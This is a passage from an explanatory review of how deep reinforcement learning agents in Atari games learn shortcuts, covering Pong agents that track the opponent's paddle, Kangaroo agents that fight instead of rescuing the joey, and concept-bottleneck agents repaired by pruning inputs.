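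A better mapping method would not necessarily solve this. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five mapping methods that alter parts of the image and found that the best choice depended on the situation. Even a map that correctly ranks every pixel by its effect will look the same for an agent that aims away from the opponent and one that follows it, if the effects are equally large in both cases.

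Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by changing the game. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They added up the map values for each object. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in DQN agents and about 20% in PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN agents failed almost completely, while the PPO agents played about as well as before. This test confirmed a weakness that the maps had suggested. Beylier and colleagues say that map totals alone cannot establish whether an agent's policy uses a feature.

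### Earlier signs of the problem

The problem in Pong was already partly known when Delfosse and colleagues called it "previously unknown". Greydanus and colleagues had studied a Pong agent that won more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the ball approached, their saliency map showed the agent responding to little except its own paddle. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves and had "overfit to the particular opponent".

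*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) describes a similar case. One agent, trained for at least 40 million frames, won all 100 test games 21–0. It played the same winning shot in every round after the first, then retreated to the lower right corner, apparently without reacting to the ball most of the time. Another agent, trained for only 500,000 frames, tracked the ball and averaged 15 points. Delfosse and colleagues cite this paper as agreeing with their own maps, although its account of the stronger agent is quite different.

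Both earlier papers describe a memorised routine, much like the Brute's, and neither claims that the agent used the opponent to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents with sticky actions, which make fixed routines unreliable, so those agents needed a cue they could respond to during play.

Neuwirth and Riley came much closer to finding the shortcut. They programmed two opponents for their version of Pong. One always tracked the ball, which they noted the standard Atari opponent also does. The other tracked the ball only while it was approaching, and moved up and down at random while it travelled towards the agent.

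Agents trained against the constant tracker often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the part-time tracker, they never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds. This is surprising because an opponent that stops tracking the ball between shots should be easier to beat. The constant tracker was probably helping the agents find the ball, although the part-time tracker's random movement may also have distracted them.

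Agents trained against the constant tracker did no better than random play when they faced the part-time tracker or a person. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position. Their part-time tracker removes this cue at the same point in a rally as LazyEnemy does.

But they proposed the idea cautiously and did not isolate the cue. A different opponent also hits the ball from different places, so the agents may have struggled with unfamiliar shots. Neuwirth and Riley also mention new situations as a cause of failure, and give no scores for the comparison with random play.

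By 2024, the suspicion and the observation that the opponent constantly tracks the ball were both three years old. Delfosse and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper and may not have known of it. Their contribution was to find the cue by name in the rules of an agent trained on the original Atari game, and then to test it with targeted changes.

### From the tree to pixel agents

The tree's tests are very strong evidence of what the tree itself uses, because they determine its action. If they compare the two paddles at some moment, the tree is using the opponent's position at that moment.

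It is less certain that the neural network behind the tree worked the same way. VIPER fits the tree to situations from ordinary play, where the distance to the ball and the distance to the opponent are almost interchangeable. Each test in the tree can use only one quantity, so VIPER may have picked the distance to the opponent even if the network used both distances or relied mainly on the ball.

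Pixel agents face the same opponent and earn the same rewards, so the shortcut is available to them too. But a pixel agent has to learn to locate the ball and the paddles, whereas the SCoBot was given the distance between the paddles directly. The ball is also much smaller than a paddle, which could make a pixel agent more likely than a SCoBot to learn the shortcut.

Beylier and colleagues trained 40 pixel agents on Pong with four algorithms. The map totals differed systematically between algorithms even when the scores were similar, so a finding about one agent may not hold for another that plays just as well.

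*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents another way of copying trained agents into trees and uses it to find and correct faults in Atari agents. *HackAtari* cites this work as a second source for the shortcut in Pong. It adds some support, but the two papers share authors, and a second tree has the same difficulty telling apart cues that almost always agree.

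Delfosse and colleagues tested pixel agents directly by hiding the opponent, and the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play.

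## Pong with the opponent hidden or held still

A Pong agent that uses the opponent's paddle to decide where to move should play badly when that paddle is invisible (the NoEnemy variation) or when it is visible but stops following the ball (LazyEnemy). Researchers tested agents on both variations after those agents had trained only on standard Pong.

### Hiding the opponent

In the paper that introduced SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues used NoEnemy, where the opponent plays unseen, to test pixel agents and SCoBots trained without human guidance. They used three random seeds for each kind of agent. Under their usual protocol, they kept the best-scoring version from each run and tested it over 20 games, with the agent always taking the action it rated highest.

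With the opponent hidden, both kinds of agent fell from winning easily to about the level of random play, which averages −20.7 on the standard game. DQN agents that learned from pixels had similar drops. One DQN agent that had easily beaten its opponent could no longer return the ball.

The size of the drop matters because an agent loses a point in Pong only when it misses the ball. If a player watched the opponent only to decide where to aim, hiding the opponent would worsen its aim, but the player would still return most balls, so rallies would get longer and it would lose few points. An agent that loses 21–0 or 21–1 is missing nearly every ball, so it must have relied on seeing the opponent to catch the ball, not just to aim it.

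How the opponent mattered is less clear. NoEnemy has the same weakness as switching off both lamps in the made-up game. The pixel agents had never seen Pong without a paddle on the left, so the unfamiliar picture alone may have disrupted their play. On its own, the test cannot show that they used the opponent's height to locate the ball.

SCoBots receive a list of objects, so an odd-looking screen can't disrupt their play. An unguided SCoBot that still received the opponent's true position would have played as before, so NoEnemy must have disturbed that entry in the list. The decision tree compares the heights of the two paddles. If a zero, for example, replaces the missing position, the comparison is wrong and the agent moves to the wrong place. The tree's rules predict this collapse, but it adds little to what the tree already showed and does not show how a pixel agent works.

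Pong is still winnable when the opponent is hidden. SCoBots trained with the opponent removed from their input could play NoEnemy, winning points with steep shots that are hard for the opponent to reach.

### Holding the opponent still

In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Suppose the opponent returns the ball from a height of 100, and the ball reaches the agent's side at 150. In standard Pong, the opponent follows the ball and ends up within a few pixels of 150, so an agent that lines up with the opponent hits the ball. In LazyEnemy, the opponent is still at 100, and the same agent misses because its paddle is only 16 pixels tall. If the ball arrives at 104, the agent hits it in both games.

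The SCoBot paper also used LazyEnemy. Its text gives no separate score for this variation, but *HackAtari* summarises the outcome as agents that could no longer catch the ball under either change. For *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues ran a new experiment with pixel agents that had trained with PPO for 10 million frames, again with three seeds. They also trained agents on LazyEnemy itself and recruited at least three people, who practised on standard Pong before playing both versions:

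| Player | Practised on | Standard Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agents | standard Pong | 16.0 ± 3.4 | −12.6 ± 2.4 |
| PPO agents | LazyEnemy | – | 18.1 ± 4.4 |
| People | standard Pong | −13.7 ± 2.3 | −12.2 ± 6.4 |
| Random play | – | – | −20.1 ± 0.4 |

The agents' score fell by 28.6 points, far more than the differences between runs. Three seeds are few, but they are enough to detect an effect this large.

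To compare players who start from different levels, the later papers use a measure called performance change:

$$PC = \frac{L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{old}}}{|L_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here $L$ is the player's lead, its score minus the score of random play on the same version of the game. $L_{\text{old}}$ is the lead in the original game and $L_{\text{new}}$ the lead in the variation. A performance change of 0 means the lead is unchanged, and −1 means it is gone. With random play scoring −20.7 on standard Pong, the agents' lead shrinks from 36.7 points to 7.5, a performance change of −0.80. The human players' lead grows from 7.0 to 7.9, a change of +0.13.

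#### The human comparison

The agents were far better than the people at standard Pong. On LazyEnemy, where the opponent stops moving between shots, nearly all of that advantage disappeared, and the two groups scored almost the same.

The human players' scores are weak evidence that LazyEnemy is no harder than standard Pong. With so few players and a spread of 6.4 points, a gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The players were also already losing by about 21 to 7 at the start, so they had little room to get worse. Players as good as the expert in the usual Atari comparisons, who averages 14.6, would make a better control group.

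Blüml and colleagues later ran a larger user study, with about 130 participants and at least eight per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Across the 15 games, average scores fell only on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

#### What retraining rules out

The agents trained on LazyEnemy provide better evidence about its difficulty. They scored 18.1, slightly more than the other agents scored on standard Pong, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The same algorithm can therefore learn to play LazyEnemy well from the same kind of screen image.

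This result also bears on the suggestion that agents follow the paddle because the ball flickers. An agent on LazyEnemy cannot use the opponent to track an approaching ball, so it has to get most of that information from the ball itself. The agents trained there evidently did this, so the ball is still usable despite the flicker, though it may be a less convenient cue.

Retraining doesn't explain why the original agents failed, however. The retrained agents had practised in every situation that LazyEnemy produces, while the original agents met some for the first time. The opponent's paddle is sometimes motionless, and because it starts moving late, it may also hit the ball from unusual positions and with its edge, returning it at unusual angles.

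Delfosse and colleagues also do not report testing the agents retrained on LazyEnemy in standard Pong. If these agents follow the ball, they should do well in the standard game without further training. Without that test, we can't rule out that they adapted to the lazy opponent as closely as the original agents adapted to the normal one.

### Six algorithms on LazyEnemy

The 2024 experiments leave open whether the problem is specific to PPO or to short training. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested agents that six algorithms had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The algorithms were DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA and two newer variants of DQN, i-DQN and M-DQN. The first variant learns a sequence of value estimates so that it can make several successive updates at once, and the second adds a term to the reward to make training more stable.

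They tested three trained agents per algorithm over 30 games each and averaged the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of outliers. The last column of this table shows how much of its lead over random play each algorithm kept, taking random play as −20 in both versions:

| Algorithm | Standard Pong | LazyEnemy | Lead over random play kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 13% |
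| C51 | 5 | −13 | 28% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 5% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 10% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 90% |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. C51 declined less than the other four, but mainly because it started with a smaller lead, and its score on LazyEnemy was only slightly better than theirs.

PPO and the DQN family both produced agents that could not cope with a motionless opponent, so the failure is not limited to one learning method. Longer training did not help either. PPO's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 in the 2024 experiment and from 18 to −15 here. These results would be expected if standard Pong rewards following the ball and following the paddle almost equally.

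Blüml and colleagues trained only the PPO agents themselves and took the other pixel agents from public collections. Those agents, trained by other people with other code, failed in the same way. The studies with NoEnemy and LazyEnemy come from overlapping teams in Darmstadt, but this result makes it less likely that a quirk of their training code caused the effect.

### Why IMPALA barely fell

IMPALA's score fell by only 3 points, and it still beat the lazy opponent by about 21 to 15. It had the best score of the six algorithms on LazyEnemy, although four of the others had done much better on standard Pong. C51 started with a lower score than IMPALA and still fell by 18 points, so IMPALA's modest starting score can't explain its small drop.

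A score of 6 is good evidence that IMPALA's agents follow the ball, because only the ball shows where a steep shot will arrive while the opponent stands still. IMPALA's result also shows that standard Pong doesn't force an agent to depend on the opponent. IMPALA's agents had the same opponent and game reward as the other agents, yet what they learned carried over to the modified game.

Blüml and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation, one of which concerns the network. IMPALA used a more complex network than the other five algorithms, which all used the small convolutional network that DQN made standard. The researchers conclude from the results across all games that an agent's architecture affects its ability to adapt more than its learning algorithm does.

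They also suggest that IMPALA's robustness probably comes from three features of its learning algorithm: V-trace (its correction for outdated experience), the collection of experience from many copies of the game, and smoother policy updates. The study tests neither explanation. IMPALA differs from the other algorithms in both its network and its learning method, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

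The network seems the more likely cause in Pong. V-trace reweights the agent's experience, but throughout that experience the opponent's height nearly always follows the ball's, so reweighting would not obviously favour the ball. A better network might locate the small ball more precisely. The opponent's height is typically a few pixels off the ball's, so an agent that can see the ball clearly has some reason to rely on it instead. This is a guess, and it does not explain why IMPALA scored only 9 on the standard game.

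A direct test would be to train PPO with IMPALA's network and IMPALA with the small one, then run both on LazyEnemy. If the network explains the robustness, the PPO agent should keep most of its score. This would need more than three runs of each, since importance maps suggest that agents with similar Pong scores can rely on different objects. The newer JAXtari experiments do not show whether the network is responsible, because they use only PPO and their pixel agents have the standard small network.

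Whatever protects IMPALA in Pong does not protect it in every game. On 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people, IMPALA lost more than half of its lead over random play.

### How far the two tests support each other

NoEnemy shows the agent an unfamiliar picture but leaves the opponent's behavior exactly as it was in training, while LazyEnemy keeps the opponent in the picture but changes how it behaves. Neither an unfamiliar picture nor unfamiliar opponent behavior alone can therefore explain the failures on both.

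If the agents depend on seeing the opponent near the height of the ball, that would explain why they failed both tests, although each failure could have a separate cause. It would also fit the decision tree and the close match between the opponent's height and the ball's. Together, these findings are strong evidence that most of the tested agents rely heavily on the opponent's position to catch the ball.

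The tests don't show which aspect of the opponent the agents use. A pixel agent sees four frames at a time, so it can detect the opponent's movement as well as its position. LazyEnemy both removes the movement and makes the position misleading. An agent might line up with the opponent, or it might take the opponent's upward movement as a signal that the ball is rising. Both rules work in standard Pong and fail on LazyEnemy.

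#### Whether the ball still counts

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents rely heavily on the opponent's position instead of the ball's. The scores are better evidence that the agents rely on the opponent's position than that they rely little on the ball's. An average score of −12.6 corresponds to winning about 8 points per game, compared with 1 for random play. If the agents had ignored the ball completely, one might expect them to do no better than random play, so the extra points suggest that the ball still has some influence. That would fit the importance maps, which highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

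But an agent that ignores the ball could also win some of these points. The opponent is frozen at the height where the ball set off, and a fairly flat shot arrives near that height, like the ball that arrived at 104 in the earlier example. An agent that lines up with the opponent will return such shots. The opponent also has less time to reach the next ball, so it may miss more often.

The NoEnemy result slightly favours this second account. With the opponent hidden, the agents fell to about the level of random play, which suggests that the ball alone was not enough to guide them. But the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different agents, and the unfamiliar picture in NoEnemy could also have disrupted its agents' response to the ball.

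A record of individual shots could show whether the agent follows the opponent or the ball, which average scores can't. For each ball that reaches the agent's side, a researcher would note the heights of the ball, the frozen opponent and the agent's paddle. If the agent follows the opponent, its paddle will stay near the opponent's height however steep the shot is. If the ball also has some influence, the paddle will end up between the two heights, and its position will show how much the agent relies on each. If the change has disrupted the agent's play more generally, the paddle will follow neither.

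#### Further versions of Pong

JAXtari, the rewritten set of Atari games, includes ten modifications of Pong, and several could help with these questions. Two simple policies make different predictions for them:

| Version of Pong | Policy that follows the ball | Policy that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent hidden | catches the ball but aims less well | misses most balls |
| Opponent still while the ball approaches | catches the ball | catches flat shots and misses steep ones |
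| Opponent moves at random | catches the ball | misses most balls |
| Opponent shifted sideways | catches the ball | catches the ball |
| Background in a new colour | catches the ball | catches the ball |

The last two versions would be useful controls. Shifting the opponent sideways changes the picture but leaves the opponent's vertical position just as informative. If an agent still plays well after that shift but fails when the opponent disappears, the unfamiliar picture is a less convincing explanation for the failure. If it fails in both cases, the drop in performance on NoEnemy is weaker evidence that the agent relies on the shortcut.

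The random opponent removes the hint that remains in LazyEnemy, because its vertical position no longer shows where the ball came from. But it is also a much weaker player, so an agent that catches only a few balls might still win points against it, and raw scores could make a poor agent look robust. The performance change partly corrects for this by subtracting the score of random play, which should also be higher against such an opponent.

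Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the unmodified games for 10 million steps, then tested them on these modifications, with three seeds and ten test games per seed. They report that performance fell on most modifications across the 15 games in their benchmark. They chart the change for each version of each game, but in the text they give no figures for Pong and do not discuss the random opponent separately.

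## Kangaroo agents that fight instead of rescuing the joey

In Kangaroo, the problem is visible in the standard game, whereas a Pong agent looks competent until someone changes the opponent. The player controls a mother kangaroo who starts on the bottom floor and has to climb ladders to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. On the way, monkeys attack her and coconuts fly and fall. In the SCoBot paper, Delfosse and colleagues report that trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and hit monkeys.

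The player earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Delfosse and colleagues quote an online description of the game in which the kangaroo's aim is to reach her joey, and they call the reward ill-defined because punching earns more in total than climbing. Their description in *HackAtari* also includes scoring in the aim, which is to "score as many points as you can" while rescuing the baby. An agent that only fights does well on the scoring part of that aim but not on the rescue.

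### How much more fighting pays

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey. Agents trained to maximise score therefore learn to fight the monkeys instead.

The figure of 4.5 is not a fixed property of the game, however. It accompanies training curves from two versions of Kangaroo, one with monkeys and one without, so it probably compares what agents earned in each. The ratio would change with the skill of the agents. Other experiments give a different picture:

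- SCoBots that reliably rescued the joey averaged 4,050 points on the original game after 20 million frames of training. Pixel agents with the same amount of training averaged only 790, and SCoBots without human guidance averaged 2,777.
- PPO agents that trained for 200 million frames averaged 13,525, about 3.3 times as much as the rescuers.

After short training, the rescuers scored more than the agents that did not complete the level, so those agents were missing a better option under the game's scoring. Only the agents trained for much longer scored far more than the rescuers, and for them the reward does seem to favour the wrong behaviour.

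Discounting makes this worse. The PPO agents in *HackAtari* trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ and would make about 15 decisions per second. If a climb took 20 seconds, or 300 decisions, the reward at the end would be discounted to $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ of its value at the start of the climb. The reward for a punch that lands within a second keeps at least 86% of its value. The agent could therefore prefer a few punches even if the rescue earned more points.

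### Removing the monkeys and coconuts

The NoDanger variation takes away the monkeys and coconuts, so the kangaroo can walk to her joey unharmed. Blüml and colleagues tested pixel agents on it in their 2025 study, and *HackAtari* reports an earlier test with PPO agents and people. These are the average scores:

| Player | Practised on | Original Kangaroo | NoDanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2025) | original | 9,669 | 19 |
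| C51 (2025) | original | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO (2025) | original | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA (2025) | original | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN (2025) | original | 14,269 | 15 |
| M-DQN (2025) | original | 13,588 | 81 |
| People (2025) | original | 460 | 2,431 |
| PPO (2024) | original | 1,838 | 0 |
| PPO (2024) | NoDanger | – | 0 |
| People (2024) | original | 2,344 | 12,200 |

All six algorithms lost nearly all of their score, including IMPALA, which had barely declined in Pong. Blüml and colleagues' object-centric agents also scored 0. Without the monkeys, both groups of people scored about five times as high, though they started from very different levels. Part of that gain must come from having more time to collect points, since the players could not die.

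An agent that has only learned to punch monkeys will score about 0 once they are gone, so the agents' sharp drop in score is unsurprising. It confirms that these agents had not learned the rescue as a separate skill, but it does not show why.

#### The agent that trained without monkeys

The PPO agent trained on NoDanger is more informative. It scored 0 after 10 million frames, even though there were no monkeys to distract it and it could earn points only by collecting fruit and reaching the joey, as the game's description encourages. It was also tested on the same version it trained on, so a change to the game could not have broken a shortcut it had learned.

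The likely reason is that the agent never came across a reward. A new PPO agent acts almost randomly, and if every action earns 0 points, it can't learn which actions are better. To reach the joey, a random player would have to cross several floors and climb the ladder on each, even though most of its button presses would interrupt its progress.

Scores from random play support this explanation. Delfosse and colleagues report an average of 52 points on the original game in the SCoBot paper, and 0 on NoDanger in *HackAtari*. In the original, monkeys come to the kangaroo, so even an unskilled player will sometimes hit one, which gives a learning agent a reward to learn from. Without the monkeys, the nearest reward is too far away for random play to reach. Delfosse and colleagues also attribute the failure to rewards that the agents could not observe during training.

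The zero-shot score alone could not have shown this. The agents trained on the original and on NoDanger both scored 0, although the first had learned to fight and the second had apparently learned nothing useful. Agents retrained on LazyEnemy in Pong played it well, but the retrained Kangaroo agent failed, so the monkeys cannot be the whole reason why agents don't rescue the joey. PPO agents also scored 0 in Donkey Kong without barrels, whichever version they had trained on.

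### Two changes that led to a rescue

#### Starting closer to the joey

*HackAtari* includes a variation called Safe and Close, which removes the monkeys and coconuts and starts the kangaroo on the first, second or third floor at random. Agents trained on it learned to reach the joey.

NoDanger had already removed the enemies, so the version where PPO failed and the version where agents succeeded differ only in the starting floor. This comparison is the best evidence that distance was the obstacle. An agent that starts on the third floor is one floor below the joey and can reach the reward while still moving more or less at random. Once it has learned this last part of the route, reaching the third floor becomes valuable too, and the agent can probably learn the route from lower floors.

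Delfosse and colleagues present the result as a training curve and do not report how these agents play when the monkeys return. An agent that can reach the joey might still give up the rescue once it learns that punching earns many points.

#### Paying for progress

In the SCoBot paper, Delfosse and colleagues kept the original game and gave the agent an extra reward for moving towards the joey, calculated from the named object positions that a SCoBot receives. These guided SCoBots completed the level 100% of the time, while the pixel agents and unguided SCoBots did not complete it.

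The main text describes the reward as based on the distance between the kangaroo and the joey. The code in the appendix is more specific. At each step it pays

$$r = d\,\Delta x - \tfrac{1}{5}\Delta y$$

where $\Delta x$ is the kangaroo's movement to the right and $\Delta y$ her movement down the screen, both in pixels. The value of $d$ is 1 on floors where the route leads right and −1 where it leads left. On the bottom floor, for example, a step of 4 pixels to the right earns 4 and the same step to the left costs 4. Climbing 5 pixels earns 1. The reward is 0 at the start of an episode and just after the kangaroo loses a life.

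Rewarding the kangaroo simply for being close to the joey would have worked badly, because the joey is at the top left and she must first go right to reach a ladder, which takes her further from it horizontally. The designers instead rewarded movement along the route. The agent also cannot gain reward overall by pacing back and forth on one floor, since its losses in one direction cancel its gains in the other.

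The repair works, but it shows only that the agent can follow a route someone has marked out for it, not that it has learned to look for the joey. Delfosse and colleagues also simplified the task by cutting the number of actions from 18 to 8, leaving out several kinds of relations and limiting how many objects the agent received. Training time fell from more than 21 hours for unguided SCoBots to about 6 hours. Testing a simplified agent without the additional reward would show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

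The method also depends on accurate object positions. In a separate test, the team gave guided neural-network agents slightly wrong positions and hid objects from them 5% of the time. The agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

### A bad reward, poor exploration and a shortcut

Three different faults can keep an agent from doing what its designers want. Some made-up numbers for Kangaroo help to separate them.

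Suppose a punch earns 200 points and the kangaroo can land six punches a minute, while a rescue takes a minute and earns 1,000. Fighting then earns 1,200 points a minute and rescuing earns 1,000, so a perfect learner would fight. This is reward misspecification, and better training would improve the agent's fighting without leading it to rescue the joey.

Suppose the designer lowers the value of a punch to 50 points. Fighting then earns 300 points a minute, so a perfect learner would rescue the joey. But an agent that has never reached the joey has no experience of the 1,000 points for rescuing it, and it will keep fighting because wandering around earns nothing. This failure comes from poor exploration, since the reward now favors the rescue.

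Finally, suppose the agent does rescue the joey, but finds each ladder by walking to a flowerpot that always stands beside it. This agent has learned a shortcut that earns full marks until someone moves the pots.

| Fault | Would the intended behaviour earn more? | Does the agent succeed at the intended task in training? | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | no | no | change what earns points |
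| Poor exploration | yes | no | start closer to the goal or reward progress |
| Shortcut | yes | yes | remove the cue or make it unreliable in training |

The Pong agents belong in the bottom row. They return the ball and win, as their designers intended, but rely on the opponent's paddle to do it. The Kangaroo agents don't rescue the joey even in the standard game, so fighting monkeys is a shortcut only in the broader sense that includes loopholes in a reward.

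Blüml and colleagues nevertheless cite the collapse on NoDanger as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The agents may well use shortcuts to hit monkeys, but removing all the monkeys cannot show this, so the collapse is poor evidence for the claim. A better test would leave the monkeys in place and change another cue the agent might use to time its punches.

Kangaroo seems to combine the other two faults. The high scores of agents with long training point to a bad reward, while the failure on NoDanger points to poor exploration. The additional reward for guided SCoBots addresses both faults because it raises the value of climbing and gives the agent feedback at every step, so its success cannot show which fault mattered more.

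HackAtari controls the starting floor and the monkeys separately, so a researcher could train agents from random floors with the monkeys present to help explain why agents fight instead of rescuing the joey. If the agents found the joey early on but later abandoned it to fight, the reward would be the main problem. If they continued to rescue it, exploration would better explain the original failure.

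### Divers in Seaquest

Seaquest seems to present a similar choice between fighting and rescuing. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. Delfosse and colleagues write in *HackAtari* that the original game rewards only shooting, not saving divers. This is why they used the reward function that ChatGPT wrote.

That account of the scoring appears to be wrong, since rescuing six divers still earns points once the enemies are gone. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, where they compare this rare reward to the one in Kangaroo. They also describe retrieving divers as the goal of the game and say the player receives points accordingly. In the user study by Blüml and colleagues, people averaged 2,626 points on the original Seaquest and 12,192 without enemies, where random play scored 0, and they could hardly have earned the higher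 score by shooting.

The original function therefore does reward rescues, but only after a long series of correct moves. The language model's function rewards the agent as soon as the submarine touches a diver, much as the Kangaroo function rewards each step towards the joey. The language model's function also subtracts 0.1 for hitting an enemy, 0.05 for being hit by a missile and up to 0.15 per step when oxygen is low, but it gives no reward for bringing the divers to the surface.

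PPO agents learned from this function, but Delfosse and colleagues do not report how many divers the agents rescued or whether they fired fewer shots. The function still rewards destroying enemies, so a higher total could come from rescuing divers or from shooting enemies. Both were part of the prompt given to ChatGPT, which described the goal as retrieving divers while "dodging and blasting" the enemies.

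Another experiment in *HackAtari* suggests that a new reward may not have been necessary. When the submarine had unlimited oxygen, agents trained with the original scoring learned to collect groups of divers and surface with them, and to destroy more enemies. They had more time to come across the reward for a rescue, just as the kangaroo had a shorter distance to cover.

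## Concept-bottleneck agents and removing the opponent from the input

Every frame a pixel agent receives includes the opponent's paddle, and there is no simple way to make its network ignore it. A SCoBot receives a list of named objects instead, so a person can delete the opponent from the list before training. Delfosse and colleagues repaired their Pong agents this way after finding the shortcut in a decision tree. They adapted the SCoBot design from image classification, where a concept bottleneck makes a model decide using only named quantities that a person can read.

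### Concept bottlenecks in image classification

Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to an answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the task between two networks. The first network, $g$, turns the image $x$ into a short list of concepts $c$ that people chose in advance. The second, $f$, predicts the answer $y$ from that list alone:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;g\;} c \xrightarrow{\;f\;} y$$

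Concept bottleneck models were tested on two tasks. One was to predict the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts that described features such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. The other was to identify which of 200 species a photographed bird belonged to, using 112 concepts for features such as wing colour. The best bottleneck models were about as accurate as a standard network, with slightly smaller errors on the x-rays (0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3) and slightly more misidentified birds (19.9% against 17.5%).

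A person can also correct a concept and see how the model's answer changes. When the researchers replaced just two of the predicted x-ray concepts with a radiologist's values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

In their last experiment, Koh and colleagues tested whether the models used the background as a shortcut. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that one species always appeared in a forest and another in a coffee shop. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network then got 62.7% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Koh and colleagues explain that several species share a concept such as a black wing, so the part of the bottleneck model that predicts concepts sees each one against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

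The bottleneck helped because the misleading cue was not among the 112 concepts. If "forest behind the bird" had been one of them, the second network could have used it. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts does not necessarily make a model more robust. In Pong, the opponent's height is one of the concepts, so a bottleneck alone does not stop the agent from relying on it.

### From a frame to an action

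A bird's wing colour is a property of one object, but a good move in Pong depends on where objects are relative to one another. SCoBots therefore have two bottlenecks in succession, one for objects and one for relations. Delfosse and colleagues write the whole policy as a chain:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu_{\mathcal F}\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the most recent frames, $s_t$, into $\Omega_t$, a list of objects with properties such as category, size, colour, and current and previous position. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a fixed set of functions $\mathcal F$ to those objects to produce $\Gamma_t$, a list of numbers. The action selector $\rho$ uses these numbers to choose the action $a_t$.

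The functions in $\mathcal F$ include the distance between two objects along each axis, the straight-line distance, speed, velocity, and the point on one object's path closest to another object. A function can also pass a property through unchanged, so that the action selector can use the ball's height.

This example uses invented coordinates to follow a Pong frame through the chain. Each pair gives the distance in pixels from the left of the screen, then from the top.

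| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objects, $\Omega_t$ | agent's paddle (140, 120); opponent's paddle (16, 90); ball (100, 92), previously (92, 88) |
| Relations, $\Gamma_t$ | ball's velocity (8, 4); ball's speed 8.9; agent to ball, vertically, −28; agent to opponent, vertically, −30 |
| Action, $a_t$ | up |

Suppose the tree moves the paddle up whenever the opponent is more than 8 pixels above it. The opponent is 30 pixels above the paddle (a value of −30), so the paddle moves up. The ball is 28 pixels above the paddle (−28), so a tree that applied the same test to the ball would make the same move.

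The two trees would make clearly different moves once the opponent stopped following the ball, as in LazyEnemy.

### Training the network and copying it into a tree

Only the action selector needs training, because in these experiments OCAtari supplied the objects from the game's memory and the relations are fixed formulas. PPO first trains a network with two layers of 64 units, since gradient-based training needs a policy it can adjust in tiny steps. VIPER then trains a decision tree to imitate the network.

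A tree that learned only from the network's own games would never see the situations that its own mistakes lead to. VIPER deals with this by letting the tree play too. The procedure, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), works like this:

1. Let the trained network play, record its action in each situation, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the newest tree play and record the situations it reaches.
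3. Ask the network which action it would take in each of them, and add the answers to the earlier data.
4. Draw a new sample from all the data, favouring situations where a wrong move is costly, and fit another tree to it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the tree that performs best.

As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, the weight of a situation in step 4 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

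where $V(s)$ is the value the network expects from playing on as usual and the second term is the value after the worst available action. Suppose the ball is about to arrive, and the network's estimates are 0.5 for moving up and −0.4 for moving down. If it would move up, the weight is 0.9. When the ball has just left the agent's paddle, every action might be worth about 0.3, and the weight is close to 0. The tree can therefore spend its limited number of tests on moves that matter. PPO does not estimate $Q$, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in its place.

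### Two ways for a person to intervene

#### Pruning concepts

A user can remove objects, their properties, relations or actions, or stop a relation from applying to particular objects. Delfosse and colleagues call this pruning, and the resulting agents guided SCoBots. For Pong, they removed the opponent and all colours, and reduced the available actions from six to four. They kept positions, previous positions, velocities and the distances along each axis.

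They also suggest a milder change, removing the vertical distance between the two paddles from the agent's input, which they say would force the agent to rely on the ball. This probably wouldn't be enough if the input still included the heights of both paddles, because a neural network can easily subtract one from the other. Removing the opponent entirely prevents the network from calculating the distance this way.

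#### Adding a reward

The second method leaves the input alone and adds a weighted sum of concepts to the game's reward:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t}\, g_t$$

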